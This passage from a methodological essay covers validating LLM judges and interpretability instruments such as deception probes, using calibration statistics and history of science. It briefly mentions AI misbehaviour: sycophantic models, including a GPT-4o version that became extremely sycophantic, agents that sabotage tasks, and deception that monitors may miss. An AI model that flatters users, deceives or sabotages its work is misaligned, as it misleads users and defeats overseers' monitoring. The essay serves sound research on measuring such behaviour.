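2. Draw a random sample of outputs from each condition and shuffle the samples together. Have people label them without seeing the condition or the judge's verdict. Leave out any outputs used to develop the judge's instructions.
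3. Estimate *q₁* and *q₀* separately for each condition.
4. Change features that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as order, length and wording, and see whether it changes. Then make small edits that should change it.
5. Correct each condition's rate using its own *q₁* and *q₀*, and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in both.

### What the rubric asks

Small differences between rubrics can produce very different findings. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used three classifiers to decide whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a vote of three language models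 on the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

The gap was widest for what Young calls sycophancy hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The combined classifier found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined classifier found one, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Young explains that the text patterns detect any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The choice of classifier also changed how the 12 models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the combined classifier and seventh according to Sonnet.

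These results suggest that mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason are two properties, each with its own rate. They support this better than Young's stronger conclusion that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from different definitions and how much from mistakes. The 74.4% figure for the text patterns is also doubtful, because Young's breakdown by hint type averages to about 82%.

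### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human raters. This percentage can be high by luck if both say "yes" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement we would expect if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. It works for any two raters, including two of Young's classifiers. These are their verdicts on 3,232 cases with one type of hint:

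| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined: acknowledged | 2,424 | 432 |
| Combined: not acknowledged | 141 | 235 |

The combined classifier and Sonnet agree on 2,659 cases, or 82.3%. But the combined classifier labels 88.4% of cases "acknowledged", and Sonnet labels 79.4% that way. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on "acknowledged" in about 70.1% of cases and on "not acknowledged" in about 2.4%, so the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is 72.5%. Kappa is therefore about 0.35, meaning they achieve only about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

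Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 agrees with a perfect rater 90% of the time, however common refusals are. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the answers are refusals but 0.43 if 5% are. Kappa is a useful summary for one dataset, but correcting a rate requires *q₁* and *q₀*.

Researchers should also compute percent agreement and kappa on the same items. In the largest study of judges so far, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where human experts chose between pairs of answers, the judges matched the humans 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that value, 85% agreement would give a kappa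 of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the humans called ties, which probably explains most of the gap.

A judge's result on one benchmark poorly predicted its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its tables give 15.) The judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close that their ranks there are unstable, but the kappa values also changed a lot between the benchmarks. Llama's fell from 0.47 to 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.88. A judge's success on chat preferences is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise refusals in steered text.

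### Order, length and wording

Norman and colleagues also measured test–retest reliability by giving judges the same items several times. Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988) did very well, but both strongly preferred answers in one position. To measure this position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for position A was from 0.5. The bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini, compared with 0.002 for the least biased judge. A judge that always chose position A would have perfect test–retest reliability and the largest possible position bias, 0.5.

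The order of the answers can change a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is low. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, but its verdict differed between the two orders for 18% of pairs. The changes must have favoured both positions about equally. Some were ordinary noise, since the judge's test–retest reliability was 0.89. Papers should therefore report how often the verdict changes when the order is swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.

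The judges in this study ran at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a language model choose the most probable token at each step. Ratings vary more at higher temperatures. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating of that answer. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the results repeatable, but it also hides borderline cases, because they then tend to get the same verdict every time.

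To test for length bias, Norman and colleagues correlated the judge's verdict with the difference in length between the two answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and they conclude that this bias is now small for the one set of instructions they tested. These values are suspiciously small, because with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would push most of the correlations above 0.01 even if length had no effect. The calculation may have cancelled out a real effect, for example by combining the two orders of each pair without also swapping the lengths. A safer, more direct test is to add empty sentences to an answer and grade it again.

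The same approach works for wording and format. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, have a language model rewrite answers without changing their meaning, and measure the judge's sensitivity as

√[average of (original score − score after rewriting)²]

They also run the judge five times on unchanged answers to see how much its scores vary. They address bias by shrinking the differences between scores and adding random noise, which guarantees that the measured biases will rarely shift the results by more than a chosen amount. This limits the visible effect of a bias, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognising a refusal.

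### Whether the verdict changes when it should

A judge that gave every text the same verdict would pass all of these tests but fail one in which the right verdict changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on seven judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence supports. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others widened the claim's scope, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins", or made the claim stronger, for example by removing "may".

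Three people labelled the edits independently, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the majority agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that extended the claim and 96 harmless ones that did not. They had the LLM judges grade each sentence, and they set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

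On average, the judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that extended the claim and kept it on 94.5% of the harmless edits. These figures are their sensitivity and specificity as detectors of such extensions. They detected 38% of the changes in scope and 26% of the changes in strength. They detected the removal of a hedge least often, at 21%.

The high cut-off partly explains the low sensitivity, since a lower one would have caught more real changes along with more harmless ones. Most of the judges were also small, cheap models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the changes, and larger models may do better. The abstract reports that changes in scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but Chen and colleagues state later in the paper that they have not measured this.

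A researcher who grades refusals can easily copy this design by taking outputs that the judge labels as refusals and adding one sentence that provides what the user asked for. Human raters should check all the edits, including those meant to be harmless. Chen and colleagues padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", and the human raters often decided that the padding had changed the claim.

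### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If *q₁* and *q₀* are known, a researcher can work back from the judged rate to the true one. Epidemiologists have long done this to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Collecting the terms with *θ* in the equation for *p* gives

p = θ(q₁ + q₀ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Subtracting 1 − *q₀* from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

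θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*, which equals the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels answers "refusal" equally often whether or not they are refusals. When *J* is 0, *p* contains no information about *θ* and the formula is undefined.

It is better to choose a judge by *J* than by sensitivity alone. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well judges detect altered reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most alterations, 94.7%, but also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning, so its *J* was only 0.65. The o4-mini judge detected slightly fewer alterations but had the highest *J*.

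Because the formula divides by *J*, it also divides every error in the numerator by *J*:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Error in θ if p is 3 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.3 points |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 5 points |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 10 points |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 30 points |

The values of *q₁* and *q₀* are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

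[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where *n* is the number of outputs that the judge graded, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of positive and negative cases that people labelled. Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

Judge scores are especially hard to correct when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of answers are deceptive, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 5.85% of the answers, and about 85% of those flags are false. Correcting with the exact values recovers the true rate of 1%. But if the researcher estimates the specificity as 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero. A random sample of 200 labelled answers would contain only about two deceptive ones, far too few to estimate the sensitivity.

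### Separate calibration for each condition

Estimating *q₁* and *q₀* once and using them everywhere saves money on human labels, but it is risky because the judge's error rates can differ between models. In the following example, which uses invented figures, Model B is Model A with a steering vector that makes refusals slightly more common. The steering also makes the answers blunter, so the judge mistakes fewer non-refusals for refusals.

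| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Rate according to the judge | 0.60 | 0.535 |
| Corrected with the model's own calibration | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Corrected with A's calibration | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Going by the judge's verdicts, steering has reduced refusals by 6.5 points, when it has really increased them by 5. Correcting B with A's calibration gives (0.535 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 0.39, and turns the apparent reduction into 11 points. In general, using A's calibration for B adds an error of

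[θ_B(q₁ᴮ − q₁ᴬ) + (1 − θ_B)(q₀ᴬ − q₀ᴮ)] / J_A

so any mismatch between the two calibrations also grows as *J* shrinks.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. With a separate calibration for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is more accurate.

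Fiedler recommends checking the difference in *J* between the models before sharing a calibration, but a shared calibration can still give wrong results when the interval for that difference includes zero. The interval included zero for another judge, whose *J* on mathematics questions was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

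Two conditions can have the same *J* and still need different corrections. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.7 in one condition, and 0.7 and 0.9 in the other, so *J* is 0.6 in both. If the true rate is 50% in both, the uncorrected rate is 60% in the first and 40% in the second. Correcting the second with the first's calibration gives 17%. Fiedler also asks for *q₁* and *q₀*, which are the values to compare.

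### How many labels the correction needs

Suppose that people label 100 refusals and 100 other answers from each of Models A and B, and that the judge grades so many outputs that sampling error in its scores is negligible. The corrected difference between the models is then 5 points, plus or minus 11 by the variance formula. This fixes the judge's confident but wrong answer, though the margin is too wide to rule out no difference. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,040 labels per model.

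But people could estimate the refusal rates without a judge, by labelling random answers and counting the refusals. For the same margin, they would need only about 765 labels per model. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, *J* has to be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%, and about 0.86 when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on pairs of chatbot answers met the condition, though one did on another benchmark.

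A method called PPI++ uses both sources of information. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

The method chooses *λ* to minimise the variance. If the judge is poor, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the rate from the human labels, so the errors do not grow sharply as *J* shrinks. This was the most dependable method in Fiedler's comparisons, but it was not always accurate. In the biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. Lee and colleagues show that such estimators become biased if positive cases are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set of outputs. Labelling a random sample from each condition avoids this bias.

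### Human labels are measurements too

These corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. If the labels contain errors, a correction can make a good judge's result worse. Suppose that 20% of answers are refusals, the judge is perfect, and the human raters mislabel 10% of the refusals and 10% of the other answers. The raters will call 26% of the answers refusals. Measured against their labels, the judge has a sensitivity of only 0.69 and a specificity of 0.97. Correcting the judge's accurate 20% with these values gives 26%, because the formula estimates the rate the raters would have reported.

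Errors that people and LLM judges share are harder to detect. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public benchmarks, the classifiers were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Longer or tidier answers may be better there, or appearance may have influenced the raters. If it did, a judge with the same weakness would seem more valid than it is.

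Disagreement among raters can reveal a gap in the rubric. In one batch of Chen and colleagues' edits, one rater thought 32 of 46 added descriptions changed the sentence's claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The same rater agreed with the others 88% of the time on the main set, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The rubric had no rule for whether a more precise description changes the claim. A majority vote would have hidden this gap, so Chen and colleagues left such edits out.

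Some items have more than one defensible label. If a model says "I'd rather not help with that" and then gives a general outline, raters could reasonably call the answer a refusal or a partial answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that this can affect the choice of judge. Researchers usually reduce the human ratings to one correct label per item and choose the judge that matches those labels most often. In the paper's experiments, judges chosen this way performed 34% worse than judges chosen with a method that allows several correct labels.

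At least two people should therefore label each item independently, marking every label they could defend. The researcher can then report the refusal rate twice, once counting disputed items as refusals and once counting them as other answers. If 46% of answers are clear refusals and 8% are disputed, the refusal rate is between 46% and 54%, and labeling more answers would not narrow that range. A steering effect of 5 points could then depend entirely on how the raters resolved the disputed items.

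## Validating an instrument when the right answer is unknown

A serious objection to validating instruments before using them is that checking an instrument requires the right answer, and anyone who had that answer wouldn't need the instrument. Researchers want deception probes, for example, because nobody can read a network's activations and decide whether the network is trying to deceive, in the way that people can read an answer and decide whether it is a refusal.

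### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins gave the objection its best-known form in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Scientists accept a result as correct if it comes from a good apparatus, but a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result (Franklin, 1999, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*). Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He thought that no formal criterion could break it, and that scientists end it by negotiation, influenced partly by their careers and social interests.

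His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Whether Weber's detector or the other six worked depended on whether waves that strong were reaching the Earth, and nobody had a known gravitational wave to test the detectors on. When a deception probe finds nothing in a new model, it is similarly unclear whether the model isn't deceptive or the probe doesn't work on it.

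The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons for siding with Weber's critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, lists them. The critics sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and found the pulses in the data. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. They also applied his method to their own recordings and saw no waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had once reported coincidences in data recorded four hours apart.

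Collins objected that an acoustic pulse is only a surrogate for a gravitational wave, so detecting one doesn't prove that an apparatus would detect the other. He was right, and the critics had to assume that a wave would affect the detector much as a pulse does. But their reasoning wasn't circular, because they could examine that assumption without knowing whether any waves were arriving. For example, they searched for long pulses to check whether the real signals might be longer than expected. Planted-feature tests of SAEs rest on a similar assumption, that real features resemble the planted ones.

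Collins was right that expectations can influence when scientists stop looking for errors. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking when their value for the gyromagnetic ratio, a magnetic property of the electron, matched their theory's prediction of 1. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value. A researcher who adjusts an SAE until its latents look sensible, and then stops, makes the same mistake. Adjusting an instrument until it reproduces an independently known result is different, because that result doesn't depend on what the researcher hopes to find next.

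### Franklin's strategies

Franklin's broader answer is a list of strategies that physicists use to argue for a result. He adds them to two from the philosopher Ian Hacking, intervention and independent confirmation. Most have a counterpart in interpretability:

| Strategy | Example from science | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known result | A new spectrometer shows hydrogen's known spectral lines | A known-answer test |
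| Find an artefact known to be there | The spectrum of a sample dissolved in oil includes the oil's own spectrum | Adding a fixed phrase to some texts and checking that the SAE has a latent for it |
| Rule out other causes | Lightning, dust and faulty telemetry could not explain signals of electric discharges in Saturn's rings | Null controls and surface baselines |
| Look for structure the instrument couldn't create | The spots of light in Galileo's telescope moved like moons and obeyed Kepler's third law | A truth probe that never scores "A and B" above "A" |
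| Intervene | Fluid injected into a cell changes its shape under the microscope as expected | Changing an input or activation and predicting the new reading |
| Use a different apparatus | Several kinds of microscope show the same dots in cells | Measuring the construct with unlike methods |

The fourth strategy fails if the instrument could have produced the structure itself. A telescope can't make stray light obey Kepler's law. But contrast-consistent search trains a classifier to treat a statement and its negation consistently, so finding this consistency afterwards isn't evidence that the classifier tracks truth. Only a consistency that the training did not reward could be evidence of that.

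Franklin's list also includes statistics. In the 1960s, particle physicists informally accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if it was three standard deviations above the background. Chance produces such a bump in 0.27% of cases, so checking 1,000 places would yield about 2.7 false particles. When someone pointed out how many graphs the field plotted each year, physicists raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which reduces the expected number of false particles per 1,000 places to about 0.06.

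The two remaining strategies need a well-supported theory, either of the phenomenon or of the apparatus. For example, theory had predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c² for the W boson, and two experiments measured about 81 and 80, which was a reason to trust the measurements. Interpretability researchers have no theory that predicts how strongly a deceptive model should activate a given direction. The superposition hypothesis, which motivates SAEs, is also much less secure than the physics behind an electron microscope. Interpretability researchers therefore have to rely more on the other strategies. Franklin doesn't claim that any combination of strategies guarantees a correct result.

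### Thermometers before temperature

Physicists once faced the problem without having even a reliable surrogate. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes it in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which the NYU lecture slides on *Inventing Temperature* quote at length. To measure a quantity *X* that nobody can observe directly, such as temperature, scientists infer it from something they can observe, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. They need a law

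X = f(Y)

but testing the law requires values of *X*, which only a trusted thermometer can supply. The choice of liquid mattered. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26, though all three agreed at 0 and 100.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. Mercury came closest. On a scale where water boils at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated value was 40, while an alcohol thermometer read 33.7. But De Luc assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton disputed this, and nobody could test it without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

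In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. If a type measures temperature, its thermometers must at least agree. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. His test assumed only that an object has one temperature at a time, so it did not depend on any theory of heat.

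Regnault's test measures reliability. SAE latents do badly on it when only the seed changes, but the subspaces spanned by the unstable latents are more reproducible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues use this result to argue that an explanation may be stable at a higher level even when its parts are not. They recommend treating the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a latent or a population, as a hypothesis that later results can revise.

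Disagreement between copies of an instrument can disqualify it, but agreement can't show what it measures, as with the sentiment probe on the random BERT. Chang also notes that if two types of thermometer had each passed Regnault's test but disagreed with each other, the test would have given no basis for choosing between them.

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang explains that people first trusted thermometers because the liquid rose when they felt warmer. They then found cases where the reading and the sensation differed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, but the thermometer gives one reading. People decided to trust the thermometer over the sensation that had originally justified it because the thermometer was more consistent. Chang calls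 this epistemic iteration, in which researchers use an imperfect standard to learn something, then use what they learned to correct the standard.

An example based on Daniel Fahrenheit's experiments shows how this can work without a known answer. He wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. The remedy Chang suggests is to start the vessel halfway between the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that temperature and repeat. Suppose the mixture alone would be at 60 degrees and the vessel contributes a tenth of the total heat capacity (the figures are invented). If the vessel starts at *v*, the reading is

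0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × v

Starting from 50, successive readings are 59, 59.9 and 59.99. The experimenter never needs to know that the answer is 60.

The loop works because the fluids move every reading towards the right value. Researchers who improve a probe by relabelling its training data have no such guarantee. If they change a label whenever the probe disagrees with it, and the probe partly tracks text length, the labels will increasingly track length too, and the probe's agreement with them will rise every round. It is safer to have people who can't see the probe's output review the disputed texts, and to change a label only if they find a reason in the text. Even then, the process may fail. Chang accepts that some starting points are dead ends, and gives alchemy as his example.

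The way researchers validated the electron microscope is a good model for extending a probe beyond the cases people can label. They first checked it against optical microscopes on objects that both could show, then used it on smaller ones. Developers could similarly test a falsehood probe on statements that people can check, then move on to harder statements in small steps, each overlapping with the last.

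### Trying the tool on a system people understand

Another method is to apply the instrument to a different system that people already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

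Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by seeing what happens when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. If they tested every transistor, that leaves 385 that stopped some games but not others. A few of these affected only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

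No such transistor exists, because each one is part of a simple circuit such as an adder, which sums binary digits. Jonas and Kording also describe an algorithm that sorted the chip's transistors into several types based on their connections, though the chip has only one physical type. They conclude that the methods found real structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor handles information, which engineering students learn as undergraduates.

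The lesion experiment correctly showed that the game didn't start without those transistors. The error was to infer that the transistors were for the game because they were necessary for it. Researchers make the same inference when they delete a component of a language model, see the model fail at a task and name the component after the task.

The microprocessor is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game. Networks also pose a problem that the chip didn't. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers delete some of a model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens), later components partly compensate, so an important component can look unimportant when it is deleted. They report a similar effect in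 zebra finches, where temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

The experiment bears more directly on ablation than on probes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a linear probe is essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which predicts what a person is perceiving from patterns of brain activity, but Jonas and Kording do not list that method. Interpretability researchers can run the missing test themselves by writing a small network's weights by hand so that it implements a known program, then checking whether their instruments recover it.

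### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists can't build a person with a known level of extraversion, so they developed ways to validate a test without a known answer. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that such a test needs a theory linking the construct to things people can observe. The theory predicts which measures the scores should correlate with and in which direction, and which measures they should be unrelated to. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* stresses that researchers should write these predictions down before they see the correlations.

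Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure in 1959. Two measures of the same construct should agree (convergent evidence), while measures of different constructs should not agree too closely (discriminant evidence). To check both, researchers measure at least two constructs with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose a probe and an LLM judge both score the same transcripts for deception and for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The figures are invented:

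| | Deception, probe | Sycophancy, probe | Deception, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, probe | 0.60 | | |
| Deception, judge | 0.35 | 0.10 | |
| Sycophancy, judge | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The probe's and the judge's scores correlate at 0.35 for both deception and sycophancy. Within each method, however, the deception and sycophancy scores correlate at 0.60. A transcript's deception score from the probe therefore predicts its sycophancy score from the probe better than its deception score from the judge, which weakens the modest support that the 0.35 correlations might otherwise give both instruments.

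A simple model shows how much of each score comes from the method. Let every score have a variance of 1, made up of a share *c* from the concept, a share *m* from habits of the method (such as giving long texts high scores) and the rest from noise. If the two methods have unrelated habits and the two concepts correlate at *r*, then

same concept, different methods: c = 0.35

different concepts, same method: rc + m = 0.60

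different concepts, different methods: rc = 0.10

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives *m* = 0.50. The method accounts for half of the variance and the concept for about a third.

This conclusion depends on the 0.10. If it were 0.33, *m* would be only 0.27, less than the concept's share, and the correlation within each method would be high mostly because the two concepts nearly coincide (*r* would be about 0.94). The problem would then be in the definitions of deception and sycophancy. A paper should therefore report the whole table, not just the agreement between methods.

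The calculation also assumes that the methods have unrelated biases. If the researcher trained the probe on the judge's labels, the probe will reproduce some of the judge's mistakes, and their agreement will overstate the share due to the concept. The Mechanistic Validity project describes a version of this comparison for circuits, which are groups of a network's components that carry out a task together. Two methods that identify the same attention heads for one task provide convergent evidence, unless they also identify those heads for every other task.

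Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the readings. No pattern of correlations is therefore enough to establish validity. A probe that tracks text length could correlate perfectly with deception in every available dataset and still be invalid as a measure of deception.

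This definition of validity is stricter than the usual one, and it helps by stating what the evidence has to be about. Deception may not meet the requirement that the attribute exists, because the best probe differs between types of deception and there may be no single property to measure. To test the causal requirement, a researcher can change the attribute while keeping the surface features fixed, and see whether the reading changes. In Jayabahu's game, for instance, changing the secret bit makes the same reply a lie. This experiment requires a way to produce the attribute, which is often easier to find than a way to detect it.

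### When several explanations fit

Sometimes more agreement can't help, because the observations don't determine an answer. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a model as identifiable if different values of its parameters *θ* always imply different distributions of the observed data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

If two explanations imply the same data, the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however much data arrives.

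For example, a network that takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1 could work in at least two ways. It could compute "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then subtract the second from the first, or it could compute "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then add them. Both programs give the right output for all four inputs, so no test of the network's behaviour can show which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues call this underspecification.

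Examining the network's hidden units can help determine which program it runs. If it has only two hidden units and they follow the first program, each unit has the same value for the input (1, 0) as for (0, 1). Nothing computed from these values could distinguish "*a* but not *b*" from "*b* but not *a*", so the network can't be running the second program.

But a network could contain both programs. Suppose it has all four units, adds up the two results and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. The total is normally 0 or 2. Deleting either program's units makes it 0 or 1, so the output stays correct. One team could show that the first program is sufficient, and another could show the same for the second, but each would be wrong to call its program *the* explanation. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination. Deleting both programs would reveal it here, because the network would then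 fail.

Méloux and colleagues connect non-identifiability to several familiar problems. Explanations that fit the same data can make different predictions about new inputs, and small choices in the analysis can determine which explanation a researcher finds. In toy models, exhaustive searches have found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. They acknowledge that identifiability is still only an analogy for most of the field, because researchers rarely state their question as a formal statistical one.

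A researcher can repeat the analysis with different seeds, datasets and settings. If the explanation changes but fits equally well, the data probably don't determine which explanation is correct. The researcher must then either find a new kind of observation that can distinguish between the explanations or limit the claim to what they share.

### Is usefulness enough?

Méloux and colleagues favour a pragmatic approach, which is to stop asking which explanation is true and treat each one as a model, judged by whether it helps people predict, manipulate and control the network. On this view, a tool needs no validation beyond evidence that its explanations help in these ways.

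*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives examples of useful interpretability work. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was then the best on ImageNet. Later work on how language models copy earlier patterns in a text helped researchers design better architectures. Potts is more cautious about how useful interpretability is for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without analysing circuits or activations.

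Success of this kind supports a claim about use:

| Success | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along a "deception" direction reduces false answers | Steering on similar prompts | Whether the direction represents deception or, say, caution |
| A probe flags agents that sabotage tasks | Monitoring similar agents | Whether the probe reads intent or signs of the sabotage itself |
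| An account of a model's weakness leads to a better design | Adopting the design | Whether the account was correct |

IQ tests, for example, can predict how well people do in graduate school, and a university could use them for that without anyone knowing what they measure. Calling the scores a measure of intelligence takes more evidence. Hacking went further and denied that the truth of a laboratory science explains its success outside the laboratory.

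A successful test is evidence for an interpretation if the result would have been unlikely had the interpretation been false. When steering along a "deception" direction reduces lies, researchers usually estimate how unlikely that was by comparing it with steering along directions for unrelated concepts. The evidence would be stronger if steering also reduced misleading but literally true answers, a surprising result that only the deception interpretation predicts.

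The pragmatic position is strongest where people can observe whether the tool works. For example, a company that uses steering to shorten answers can count the words. A monitor for hidden deception is harder to check, because the most important cases are the ones nobody notices, and its record of successes includes only deceptions that someone caught in another way. Anyone who relies on the monitor for the unnoticed cases is assuming that it measures something they share with the known ones. The monitor's usefulness on known cases doesn't establish that.

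### Unvalidated tools in exploration

Unvalidated tools are easier to justify when researchers only want ideas to test. Potts wants the field to keep its "wild exploratory experiments" alongside careful theory. A false lead wastes the time it takes to check. If one latent in 100 matters for some behaviour, but one in ten on a crude tool's list does, researchers using the list check an average of ten latents per discovery instead of 100. Requiring full validation before anyone could use the tool would waste effort.

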